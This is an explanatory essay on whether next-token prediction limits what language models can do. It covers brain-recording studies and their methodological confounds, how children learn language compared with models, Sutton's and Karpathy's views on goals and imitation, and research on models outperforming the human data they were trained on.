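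Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, re-examined Schrimpf's data and traced much of the result to how researchers had divided the recordings. To test a formula fairly, researchers fit it on some of the data and check it on the rest. Schrimpf and colleagues had shuffled the sentences first, so a sentence could be in the test set while its neighbours from the same passage were in the training set. Brain signals drift slowly, so recordings from neighbouring moments look alike whatever the person is reading. Hadidi and colleagues built a model that used only information about which items were close together in time. With shuffled data, it matched or beat GPT-2 on all three datasets.

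They then kept neighbouring items together, so that whole passages, sentences or stories went into the test set. Among models that take context into account, those that predicted the next word better no longer fitted the brain recordings better. GPT-2 still fitted the recordings to some extent, but much simpler information explained most of this fit. The table shows how much of this fit each simple model could also explain.

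| Recordings | People | Closeness in time (shuffled data) | Position and word rate (neighbours kept together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans during reading of short passages | 10 | Over 80% | Over 85%, with fixed word embeddings added |
| Implanted electrodes during reading of sentences | 5 | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Scans during listening to stories | 5 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Position means how far into a passage, sentence or story the person is. It isn't always a confound, because the meaning of a sentence also builds up as it goes on. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusion to these three datasets. They report that in studies with longer, more natural stories, models that predict words better often do fit brain recordings better. Antonello and Huth found the same correlation in their own data, and their objection still applies to those studies.

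### Signals before the word

The signals that Goldstein and colleagues found before each word seem to be more direct evidence of prediction, because they don't depend on comparing models. But researchers could find such signals even if the brain predicted nothing, because neighbouring words carry information about each other. If the next word is "Holmes", the current word is quite likely to be "Sherlock". A formula given "Holmes" can therefore reproduce part of the brain's response to "Sherlock", which the person is hearing at that moment.

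*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) first repeated Goldstein's result with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Three people had each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. The signal just before they heard a word was related to that word, and more strongly when the word was predictable.

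They then applied the formula to the sound of the audiobook instead of the brain recordings. A sound recording can't predict anything, yet the embedding of the coming word was still related to the sound before it, and more strongly for predictable words. The sound of Goldstein's own podcast gave the same results.

Goldstein and colleagues knew about this risk and tried to correct for it, for example by removing repeated word pairs and subtracting the previous word's embedding from the next word's. Schönmann and colleagues found that the effects in the sound survived such corrections too. Subtraction changes the numbers that represent a word, but the new numbers can still identify the word, so the formula can still be fitted to what usually precedes it.

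Another of their datasets came from 27 people who listened to computer-generated speech. The effect of predictability was absent from the sound and not reliably present in the brain recordings, as one would expect if the brain signal simply followed the sound. But these people each heard less than a tenth as much speech, so a real effect could have gone unnoticed.

The correlations may also explain the finding about mistaken guesses, apparently the strongest evidence for prediction. GPT-2 calculates its guess from the preceding words, so the guess will usually be more closely related to what the patient has just heard than an unexpected word is. The guess could therefore fit the earlier signal better than the actual word does, even if the patient expected nothing.

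In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion to Schönmann's group but disagree about the cause. They used the Sherlock Holmes recordings and Goldstein's podcast data, and separated the training and test data in time, so the shuffling problem can't explain their results. The signals before each word remained even after they removed the influence of the previous eight words from its embedding, which they took to rule out correlations between neighbouring words as the explanation. That inference seems premature, because similar corrections failed on plain sound.

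In their main test, they checked whether a formula fitted to the brain's response after a word also worked before it, as it should if the brain activates the word's representation early. They fitted the formula to the signal about 300 milliseconds after a word began and applied it to earlier moments. It worked only for a short period just before the word, at most about 400 milliseconds, and failed even there once they removed the correlation between brain activity before and after the word. Removing that correlation left the original signal before the word largely intact.

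So the brain's activity before a word doesn't look like an early copy of its activity on hearing it. The brain could still be predicting the word if it stores expected words in a different form from heard ones. Azizpour and colleagues found that the form of a heard word keeps changing even after the word has arrived, so there may be no fixed pattern for a prediction to match.

They also tried Caucheteux's test on their faster recordings. Adding the next word to the formula helped only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, when the next word had usually already started. Adding earlier words helped straight away, which suggests the brain holds on to words it has already heard. They suggest the slower scans, which average over about 1.5 seconds, may have picked up an expectation about the general meaning rather than about a particular word.

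A newer analysis confirms that the results depend heavily on the controls. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) reports that about half of its raw comparisons between models and brain signals were positive. With matched controls, 67 of 432 summary comparisons remained positive. These included 29 of the 144 for a podcast dataset recorded with implanted electrodes, but none of the MEG comparisons.

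The brain may still predict words. Schönmann and colleagues say they are questioning only this way of measuring prediction, not its role in language. Antonello adds that fitting formulas to recordings gives only correlations, and that claims about mechanisms need experiments with some kind of intervention.

### Surprise, reading times and the case against prediction

Brain responses after a word give steadier evidence. Researchers have known since 1980 that an unexpected word produces a larger N400, an electrical response about 400 milliseconds after the word. People also read predictable words faster. *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* describes several studies in which surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is according to a language model, accounted for the size of the N400, though it sometimes predicted too large or too small a response. *Neural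 recordings of continuous speech reveal robust signatures of prediction* reports that the brain responses of people listening to English as a second language reflected the predictability of sounds, words and sentences, as native speakers' responses had in earlier work.

But a word that is hard to predict is usually also hard to connect to what came before. A reader who predicted nothing and took longer to make sense of an odd word would show many of the same effects. So researchers looked for cases where readers react before the word arrives. In 2005, Katherine DeLong and colleagues used sentences that led readers to expect "a kite" but continued with "an airplane". The N400 seemed to grow at "an", which is no harder to understand than "a" and is surprising only to someone who already expects "kite". In 2018, nine laboratories repeated the experiment with 334 people. They confirmed the effect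 on the noun but found no clear effect on the article.

Falk Huettig and Nivedita Mani argued in 2016 that prediction helps people understand language in some situations but is probably not necessary. Goldstein's guessing experiment is consistent with this, because people who followed the story still guessed most of its words wrongly. However, speakers in conversation take turns with almost no gap, which would be difficult if listeners couldn't anticipate how a sentence would end. This doesn't conflict much with Huettig and Mani's view, because listeners can anticipate roughly what someone is about to say without guessing every word. A next-token predictor, in contrast, has to produce probabilities for every token.

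Surprisal also predicts people's difficulty less well where reading is hardest. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", which means "The horse that was raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again at "fell". Language models also assign such words high surprisal, but *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures* notes that surprisal systematically underestimates how much trouble they cause people. A word's probability doesn't measure the effort of going back over the sentence.

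In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler compared families of language models and found that the larger models predicted text better but predicted human reading times less accurately. The larger models underestimated how long people spend reading names. A plausible reason is that few names are rare in billions of words of training text, while a person may be seeing a name for the first time. Once a model predicts text better than people do, lowering its loss further can make it less like a person. GPT-2 may have resembled Goldstein's listeners so closely partly because it was a fairly weak model.

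### Scott Alexander's argument about levels

The recordings don't settle whether calling a system a next-token predictor is a reason to doubt that it thinks. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that using the label this way confuses the process that produced a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped people through survival and reproduction, but someone solving a maths problem isn't thinking about having children, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy with a brain that evolved to promote reproduction. Similarly, a model trained to predict tokens need not be thinking about tokens.

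Alexander distinguishes several levels, which the table sets side by side.

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the learner | Evolution, through survival and reproduction | AI companies, for profit |
| How it learns | By predicting sensory input | By predicting tokens |
| What it acquires | Knowledge of the world and methods such as carrying the one | Probably also a world model |
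| How the hardware does it | For example, doughnut-shaped patterns of activity in cells that track location | For example, the curve that Claude uses to count characters in a line |

Alexander's account of learning relies on predictive processing. To predict what a tiger will do, a brain has to learn that tigers pounce and estimate where this one will land. A child learns addition partly by predicting the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Alexander calls that example an oversimplification, and says that predicting sensory input is closely analogous to predicting tokens, but not exactly the same.

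The central point holds even if predictive processing is false. Evolution alone shows that optimizing for a simple criterion can produce a mind that does things outside that criterion. So "it only predicts the next token" can't by itself show that a model doesn't think, just as "it only evolved to reproduce" can't show that about a person. Calling a system a next-token predictor still gives some indication of where it may fail, as the star puzzle showed. Alexander accepts this and expects people and models to differ, perhaps in important ways.

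His claim that people are next-sense-datum predictors in the same sense is weaker. It depends on prediction being the brain's main way of learning, which recordings of adults listening to stories can't establish. Even if the brain did learn mainly by prediction, it might not think like a language model. Othello-GPT and the orbit networks learned different things from prediction when researchers changed the training data or how much of the past a network could use, and the differences between a brain and a language model are much larger than those changes.

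Even if the training objective is compatible with thinking, that doesn't establish that models think. Alexander says that what goes on inside both people and models looks like good, normal thinking. Evidence for the claim about models has to come from studying them, and the line-break study he relies on covers one narrow task.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A brain predicts a continuous stream of sight, sound, touch and signals from the body, whereas a language model predicts symbols from a fixed list, in text that people thought worth writing down. Those people have already done some of the hard work of deciding what matters in a scene. A child also learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model is trained on.

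Someone listening to a podcast is in much the same position as a model under teacher forcing, because the actual next word arrives regardless of what was predicted. In most of life, people can act to find out more. A child who wonders whether a cup will break can drop it, and someone who doesn't understand a remark can ask what it meant. In Friston's version of the theory, such actions are as important as perception. A base model never affects its training text, so it can't run experiments to reduce its uncertainty. Reinforcement learning changes this to some extent, for example when a model runs its own code and receives the output.

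People also keep learning. Someone who hears the monkey story may remember it next week and expect different things from the next story. A chatbot's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, though it can use whatever is in the current text, and some products save notes for later. The fixed parameters are probably one reason for GPT-5's poor results on long-term memory storage.

Finally, people have goals, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton considers essential to intelligence. Predictive processing has long had trouble explaining goals. An animal that only wanted to avoid surprise could sit in a dark, silent room and predict its input almost perfectly, but it would starve. Friston and his colleagues answer that evolution has given animals fixed expectations, such as being fed and warm, so hunger counts as an error that the animal must act to correct. A base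 model has no such expectations. It can lower its loss equally well by predicting a recipe or a cry for help, and nothing in its training makes one outcome in the world better than another. Post-training adds preferences, but developers choose what to reward, and by then the model has already done much of its learning.

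## A child's first words: how human learning differs in data, senses and goals

Children learn to talk from far less language than a language model is trained on. Much of it comes from people speaking to them about things that both the child and the speaker can see. Children also talk partly to get what they want.

### How large the gap is

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates how much language people hear or read as they grow up. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, or 12 million a year, while a child who hears little speech gets about a tenth of that. Books can add another 10 million words a year, so a 20-year-old who reads a lot may have heard or read 400 million words.

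Frank compared this with GPT-3, trained on 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, trained on a trillion. Among newer models, Olmo 3's base model trained on about 6 trillion tokens, and TeamDay's *Andrej Karpathy* gives 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. Llama 3's total is about 11 trillion words, using the common rule of thumb that an English token is three-quarters of a word. A child hearing 12 million words a year would need more than 900,000 years to hear that many.

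| Person | Words met so far | Llama 3's training text is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 1.9 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 190,000 |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 28,000 |

These ratios exaggerate how badly models learn language itself. Llama 3's text covers many languages, as well as law, medicine and programming, which five-year-olds know little about. It is more informative to look at models trained on only as many words as a child hears. Frank wrote in 2023 that such models produced incoherent text at best and couldn't pick up a new task from a prompt, while even a child who has heard little speech can learn the rules of a new board game.

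He suggests several reasons for the gap. Evolution may have prepared children's brains to expect objects, events and other people. Children can also connect words with what they see and touch. Adults simplify their speech and respond to what the child does. Part of the gap may come from the tests, since researchers usually give children simple tasks and plenty of help.

### Sixty-one hours from one child's camera

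*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a network could learn by connecting words with sights. The study used video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1 percent of his waking hours in that period and provided 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

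One part of their system turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and utterance came from the same moment, and less alike if they didn't. If adults often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word and the sight of a ball end up with similar numbers. This method differs from next-token prediction, but it too needs no labels or built-in knowledge of language.

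The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four frames from the child's recordings and having it pick the frame that matched. On 22 words, such as "car", "crib" and "stairs", it was right 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A version trained on randomly paired frames and utterances scored only 26.7 percent, so the original network had learned from how speech and images were paired. CLIP, a similar system trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 percent.

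The network did much worse on photographs of single objects against a white background, which resemble the pictures in laboratory studies of infants. Across 64 kinds of object it scored 34.7 percent, compared with 99.4 percent for CLIP. Some of the objects' names were rare in the recordings, with "pizza" and "kayak" coming up only three times each, compared with 481 times for "ball". The network also confused "hand" with sand, because adults mostly mentioned the child's hands when he was playing in sand.

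The model didn't learn to speak or to understand sentences. It was trained on still frames, which probably makes verbs hard to learn, and on transcripts, so it didn't have to find words in a stream of sound. It went through the recordings many times, whereas a child lives through each moment once. It also relied on the child's choices about what to look at and pick up, and couldn't make such choices itself.

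Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models don't need as much input as they get. His study supports that for a few common nouns. It is harder to say how much of children's advantage comes from their senses. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large model, so the data gap nearly vanishes if we count bytes instead of words. But children born blind also learn to talk well, from about as many words as other children, so sight can't be the main explanation.

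### Models on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits language models to about as many words as a child encounters. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that models in the standard tracks can train on at most 10 million or 100 million words and go through them up to ten times, with no limit on computing power. A child who hears 10 million words a year would take one year or ten years to hear that many. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the challenge aims to find more efficient training methods and to make models similar enough to people that experiments on them might tell us something about people.

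One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024, scored about 86 percent after training on 100 million words and about 81 percent after 10 million. Individual people score about 89 percent. On EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the world, the same model scored below 60 percent even after training on 100 million words, where guessing would give 50 percent.

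GPT-BERT combined next-token prediction with masked prediction, in which a model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In 2025 the organisers ranked performance on language tasks separately from similarity to people, and a model trained only on masked prediction came first on language tasks in the 10-million-word track. The choice of which words to hide changed during its training. So the most successful systems at this scale have not relied on next-token prediction alone, perhaps because masking lets a model learn more from each sentence.

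The competition had used English text for training, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. A separate competition, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), covers only Chinese.

These models still learn under conditions that no child does. They can go through the same text ten times, which is like a child hearing the same year of speech ten times over. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 percent of the text in the first edition was of a kind that a child might plausibly encounter. But more childlike text doesn't seem to help reliably. *BabyBabelLM* also describes a study in which training on speech addressed to children didn't consistently improve models' grammar in English, French or German. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that neither dialogue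 nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to make such a model communicative.

These results make it less likely that children learn faster just because they hear better sentences. They don't rule out that the way adults talk to children helps, because a transcript leaves out what the adult was pointing at.

### Possible and impossible languages

BabyLM's grammar scores bear on the linguist Noam Chomsky's long-held argument that children hear too little speech to work out a grammar unless they are born with limits on what a grammar can be. In a 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, Chomsky and two co-authors applied this argument to ChatGPT. They wrote that such programs are equally good at learning languages that are possible for humans and languages that are impossible for them, and so can't explain why human languages have the form they do.

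In one example of an impossible language, speakers negate every sentence by adding "no" after the third word. This counting rule is simple, but no known language works this way, because grammar operates on phrases rather than numbered positions.

*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou et al., 2024) tested Chomsky's claim that language models learn possible and impossible human languages "equally well". The researchers altered English text in several ways and trained a new copy of GPT-2 on each version. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence at random, and others reordered them by a fixed rule or reversed them. Another moved the verb ending four words to the right, turning "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" into "He clean his very messy bookshelf s". GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently than the impossible versions, which contradicts Chomsky's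 claim.

The random shuffles were hardest, but they are poor evidence about how the model learns, because even a perfect predictor would have a higher loss on them. A sentence of ten different words can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so random shuffling can add up to 21.8 bits to the sentence's total loss, or about 2.2 bits per word. A fixed shuffle that can be undone adds no information, so a perfect predictor would do as well on it as on English. Only shuffles of this kind test whether the model learns natural languages more easily.

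*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes a similar objection. It points out that models struggled most with random shuffles and learned several of the other impossible languages easily, both in Kallini's experiments and in a later study. It also cites a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, in which an older type of network learned unnatural languages as easily as real ones. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, whom the reply criticises, think the same kind of evidence shows that transformers and people have similar learning biases.

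The linguist Tim Hunter pointed out another problem in 2025, which was that Kallini and colleagues hadn't compared the impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. In the verb-ending experiment, the natural rule puts the ending right next to the verb. A model could learn this rule better just because nearby words are easier to relate, even if it isn't sensitive to phrases.

GPT-2 therefore has some preference for natural word order, but nobody has shown that it shares the limits that Chomsky attributes to children. Those limits are themselves an inference from existing languages, since it would be unethical to raise a child on an impossible one. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) suggests a more modest use for models, which is to study where the boundary comes from. If Chomsky is right, models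 can learn languages that people can't. That counts against using them as theories of how children learn, but it doesn't make them less intelligent.

### Sutton's objection: nothing to aim for

Richard Sutton, who received the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that he thinks language models learn from the wrong kind of data. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and a goal as what makes one action better than another. Training text shows a model what a person said next, but not whether saying it was a good idea. Sutton also rejects the idea that predicting the next token is a goal, because the prediction doesn't change what comes next.

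A thirsty toddler who says "mih" is trying to get milk, and can try again if it doesn't work. A model trained on a transcript of the scene learns that the next word was "milk" without wanting milk itself.

Patel answered that a model can predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton agreed that it would produce an answer, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the user did something else, because it would not change as a result. Patel pointed out that models do adapt within a single conversation, for example by switching approaches to a maths problem. Sutton wants a system whose knowledge keeps changing. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he complained that a chatbot's weights never change while it talks to people.

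Sutton told Patel that imitation is not a basic learning process in animals, and that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples to copy. He defended a narrower claim to Sequoia Capital, that a child who is told the capital of France is Paris hears the word but isn't shown which muscles to move to say it. Javed, Sutton's former student and now co-founder of his company, added that copying another speaker's exact muscle movements would produce a different sound, because no two mouths are the same. A language model doesn't have this problem, because it writes with the same tokens it reads.

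*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that human data can make a system competent at many things but will probably not make it superhuman in many important areas, because new theorems and technologies aren't in the data yet. It instead proposes systems that learn over months or years from a continuous stream of their own actions and observations, with rewards that come from the results of those actions.

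They use a cake to illustrate the difference. An expert can read a recipe and judge whether it looks good, and developers can train a model on that judgement. But the model can't then discover a recipe that the expert wrongly dislikes. It can if people bake the cake and their reports of how it tastes serve as the reward. Other rewards might be a heart rate, an exam result or the strength of a new material. Physics World reports that Silver illustrated the idea in a lecture with a video of a baby picking up toys and putting them down.

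Sutton's point about goals is right for base models, but he goes too far when he says that mimicking people doesn't build a model of the world. Othello-GPT learned to track the board by predicting other players' moves. Reinforcement learning also gives a language model a goal, at least during training, and the mathematical results discussed later came from systems trained this way. Sutton accepts that finding a proof can be a goal, but replies that the rules of mathematics are known, whereas a system in the physical world has to learn what its actions will do.

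### Evolution, culture and ghosts

In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied that animals don't start from nothing either. His example is a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within minutes. It couldn't learn this by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for a reward, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Language models need a starting point too. Rerunning evolution is impractical, so developers pretrain the models on internet text, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution".

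The comparison helps to explain why a model needs so much data before it can learn anything quickly. But evolution can't have given children the amount of specific knowledge that a model gets from text. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or about 750 megabytes, and Chinchilla's parameters take up nearly 200 times as much space. The genome is too small to specify the strength of every connection in the brain, and no child inherits English. Evolution seems to have supplied a good way of learning and some ready-made abilities, while pretraining supplies a huge amount of specific knowledge along with whatever methods of learning it produces.

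Patel replied mainly by pointing to culture. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how skills pass between generations. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, and no individual could work them all out alone. Young hunters have to copy their elders first and improve on the method later. Sutton agreed with this account but called such learning a small addition to trial and error. He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

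This seems to underrate culture. Squirrels learn well from experience but don't build rockets, so the abilities they share with people can't explain why people do. Still, copying an elder isn't much like next-token training, because a young seal hunter watches, tries, and finds out whether the seal escapes. Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals don't learn from direct examples of what to do. He suggests that the closest equivalent for a language model is to read a worked example, attempt a problem and receive a reward if the answer is right, which is reinforcement learning with a demonstration in the prompt.

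In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. In a transcript of the podcast, he described imitation as reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one token long. He also compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were still worth using. His description of imitation leaves out a difference, which is that imitation supplies the right answer while a reward only grades the learner's own answer. But this difference supports his practical point that the two methods complement each other, because a model that has never read any mathematics would almost never stumble on a correct proof, and so would have nothing to reinforce. In the 2026 interview, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", though he thinks researchers who are fond of prior knowledge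 tend to neglect learning.

Karpathy concludes that developers are making "ghosts" rather than animals, meaning imperfect copies of humanity distilled from its documents. In *The space of minds*, he traces the difference to what shaped each. Animals had to survive in a dangerous world full of other animals, where failing at a single task could kill them, so they became broadly competent. Models had to imitate text, then solve whatever tasks their developers chose, then please users. A model that can't count the letters in "strawberry" faces no such penalty, which may be why models can be very good at one task and very bad at a similar one. He thinks further training might make ghosts more like animals, or they might stay as different as planes are from birds.

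### Less efficient, or different in kind?

If the gap were only a matter of efficiency, better methods should let a passive predictor reach a child's level with a child's data. BabyLM models have come fairly close in grammar. A general-purpose network can learn most of what BLiMP tests from 100 million words, so much of the other 11 trillion probably goes into knowledge of the world and handling unusual requests. Small models remain far behind children in those areas, and nobody knows whether closing the gap requires a better algorithm, a better starting point or a body.

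Children also learn by pursuing goals, whereas a base model can't act to find something out, however many transcripts it reads. *Why Children Learn Language Faster Than AI*, an article in Neuroscience News, describes a theory by the psychologist Caroline Rowland and her colleagues in which this kind of activity is central. According to Technology Networks, children who point, crawl or babble create their own chances to learn, and can adapt as they go. A child who points at a dog hears the word "dog" just when it is useful. This is a difference in kind between a child and a base model, though post-training and access to tools have begun to narrow it.

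Neither difference rules out general intelligence. A learner that needs a lot of text can still learn a subject if people have written enough about it, and Llama 3 was trained on far more text than any person could read. This need matters most where little has been written, such as in a new field of research, a craft taught by demonstration or the habits of a particular workplace. A new employee can pick these up in a few weeks by watching, asking and making mistakes, but a model with fixed parameters has to rely on whatever notes fit into its context.

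## A chess model that outplays the players it learned from: whether human data sets a ceiling

A model that learns from human writing may also be limited by it. If it predicted people perfectly, it would play chess or diagnose illnesses only as well as the people in its data, because it would make their mistakes as often as they do. Larger networks and more text would make the imitation more exact without making the chess or the diagnoses any better.

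Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this argument. Suppose that k people answer the same questions and contribute equally to the training text on each one. A perfect predictor gives every answer the average of these people's probabilities, so its average score R is the average of theirs:

R(model) = [R(person 1) + … + R(person k)] / k ≤ R(best person)

If three players find the best move in 50, 60 and 70 percent of positions, a model trained equally on their games finds it in 60 percent. It can't beat the strongest player and usually does worse. But the proof of this limit applies only if the model picks moves in proportion to its probabilities, at a temperature of 1.

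### Chess at a low temperature

Zhang and colleagues tested other temperatures on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. New players on Lichess start at 1500, so even the highest cap left out most good players. The models learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. Like Othello-GPT, they weren't given the board or the rules, and the records didn't include the players' ratings.

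To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three of its weaker settings. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most likely character, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, but the model capped at 1500 didn't surpass the players it learned from. Elsewhere, the paper rates the model capped at 1000 at about 1450. A player with a 450-point advantage can expect to score about 93 percent against the weaker player.

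The ratings are indirect because the models never played people. Zhang and colleagues calculated Stockfish's rating from its games against programs that imitate human players at known levels. But the margin of error on the weakest setting was about 45 points, far too small to explain a gain of 450.

### How a vote removes mistakes

A low temperature works like a vote among the players. Suppose that in some position 40 percent of players find the best move, and the rest split evenly over six blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40 percent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which gives 0.16 for the best move and 0.01 for each blunder, so the best move's share rises to 0.16/0.22, or about 73 percent. If the other 60 percent of players all make the same blunder, lowering the temperature makes the model play the best move less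 often.

| Temperature | Best move chosen, six different blunders | Best move chosen, one shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats the best player if and only if always taking the most likely move does. They give two cases where this holds. In one, a single player knows the best move but sometimes picks at random, so even one person's games can be enough. In the other, each player is good at different positions. Suppose each of ten players is perfect in a different tenth of all positions and otherwise picks at random among 20 legal moves. Each finds the best move only 14.5 percent of the time. Averaged over the ten players, the best move in every position has a probability of 14.5 percent and every other move has 4.5 percent, so a model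 that learns these probabilities and always takes the most likely move never makes a mistake.

The researchers also used Stockfish to analyse 100 games played by the model capped at 1000. Using the low temperature instead of a temperature of 1 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of only about 2 percentage points per move, but by over 5 points in some positions, as one would expect if it helps mainly by avoiding an occasional blunder. The model was still weak, choosing Stockfish's preferred move 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent.

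Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. That would explain why the highest cap produced no gain. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the cap rose, but this is fairly weak evidence because it compares only three collections of games. Strong players might also agree more often because they are right, and the measure doesn't separate shared good moves from shared mistakes.

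The comparison with voting is also incomplete because almost every position after about move 15 is new, so no group of players has voted on it. The model has to estimate what players would do from positions that are similar in relevant ways. Its internal activations tended to group positions by who was winning. The result therefore depends on generalisation as well as on a tally of human moves. However, Zhang and colleagues say that it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

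### Choosing the right expert and combining several

People often share misconceptions, which a majority vote doesn't correct. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can exceed its sources, only one of which relies on errors that differ from person to person. They tested each one with facts about fictional people and places, so that the models couldn't already know the answers. The training text came from simulated experts, each of whom held some true beliefs and some false ones.

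The researchers call this averaging of errors "skill denoising." A version of GPT-2 trained on text from 100 experts, who each had only 20 percent of the facts right, answered over 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it scored close to the experts' 20 percent.

Skill selection works even when most people share a mistake, if people write more about what they know. In the shared blunder example, suppose that each of the 40 percent who know the right answer writes twice as much about it as each of the other 60 percent. The right answer then makes up 57 percent of the text, and sampling at a low temperature selects it.

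Selection can even beat every expert at a temperature of 1, because it drops the assumption that everyone contributes equally on every question. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that this requires

average over questions of (score of a − score of b) × (a's share of the text − b's share) > 0

Suppose a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions and 50 percent of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer has the opposite scores. Each writes 90 percent of the text on their own subject. On a test split equally between the two subjects, each expert scores 70 percent, but a model trained on their text scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 percent. If both wrote equally about both subjects, the model would also score 70 percent. In the experiment, each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, yet the model came close to a perfect score when there were enough experts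 and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

Both methods recover answers that somebody already had, whereas skill generalisation combines knowledge to answer a question that nobody in the data could. For example, one expert might know which country a person was born in, and another that country's capital. Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that some expert knew. On two-step questions that no single expert could answer, the model was right 34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type.

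This is a poor result, because the model could recall nearly all the individual facts, and a person who knew them would find the questions easy. Rewording the training text raised the score only to 37 percent. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, its score rose above 60 percent. Each step in this chain of thought needed only one fact, so the model had to select knowledge rather than combine it. The study doesn't cover whether a model can discover skills that no expert had.

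### Asking for someone wiser

In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever about the argument that human data sets a ceiling. Sutskever replied that you could ask a good enough network, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" Even if no such person exists, he argued, the network could extrapolate from ordinary people to someone far more able, because predicting ordinary people well requires learning how their thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to what they do. He expected this to work to a decent degree, but not without limit.

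Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), written under the pseudonym janus, makes the broader claim that a predictor learns the rules by which text develops, much as a physicist learns laws of motion. On this view, a prompt sets the starting conditions, and the model can then continue situations that nobody has written about. A dataset's teaching is therefore limited by "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", where "their" refers to everything recorded in the data, rather than by the ability of its most capable author.

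For example, Tycho Brahe's records of Mars's positions implied that the planet moves in an ellipse, but Kepler worked this out only after Brahe's death. The doctor's note in AGI Friday is another example. Zhang's proof doesn't apply to the note, because the word "fever" records what happened to the patient rather than a choice the doctor made well or badly. Yudkowsky's distinction between predictors and imitators depends on cases like this.

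There is less evidence that asking for a wiser person works. The chess experiment doesn't test it, because the game records had no ratings, so nobody could ask the model to play like a grandmaster. Janus cited Decision Transformer, a network that learns from records of attempts at a task, each labelled with the reward it earned. A user can then ask it for a higher reward than any in the data. But its designers had shown that this works with random data only on a toy problem. When other researchers trained it on the random movements of simulated robots, it achieved 4 percent of what it managed with expert data. Human writing contains far more skill than random movement does, so Sutskever could still be right. The result suggests, though, that asking for excellence works only if the training data includes some good examples.

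### Why a predictor might not give the answer it knows

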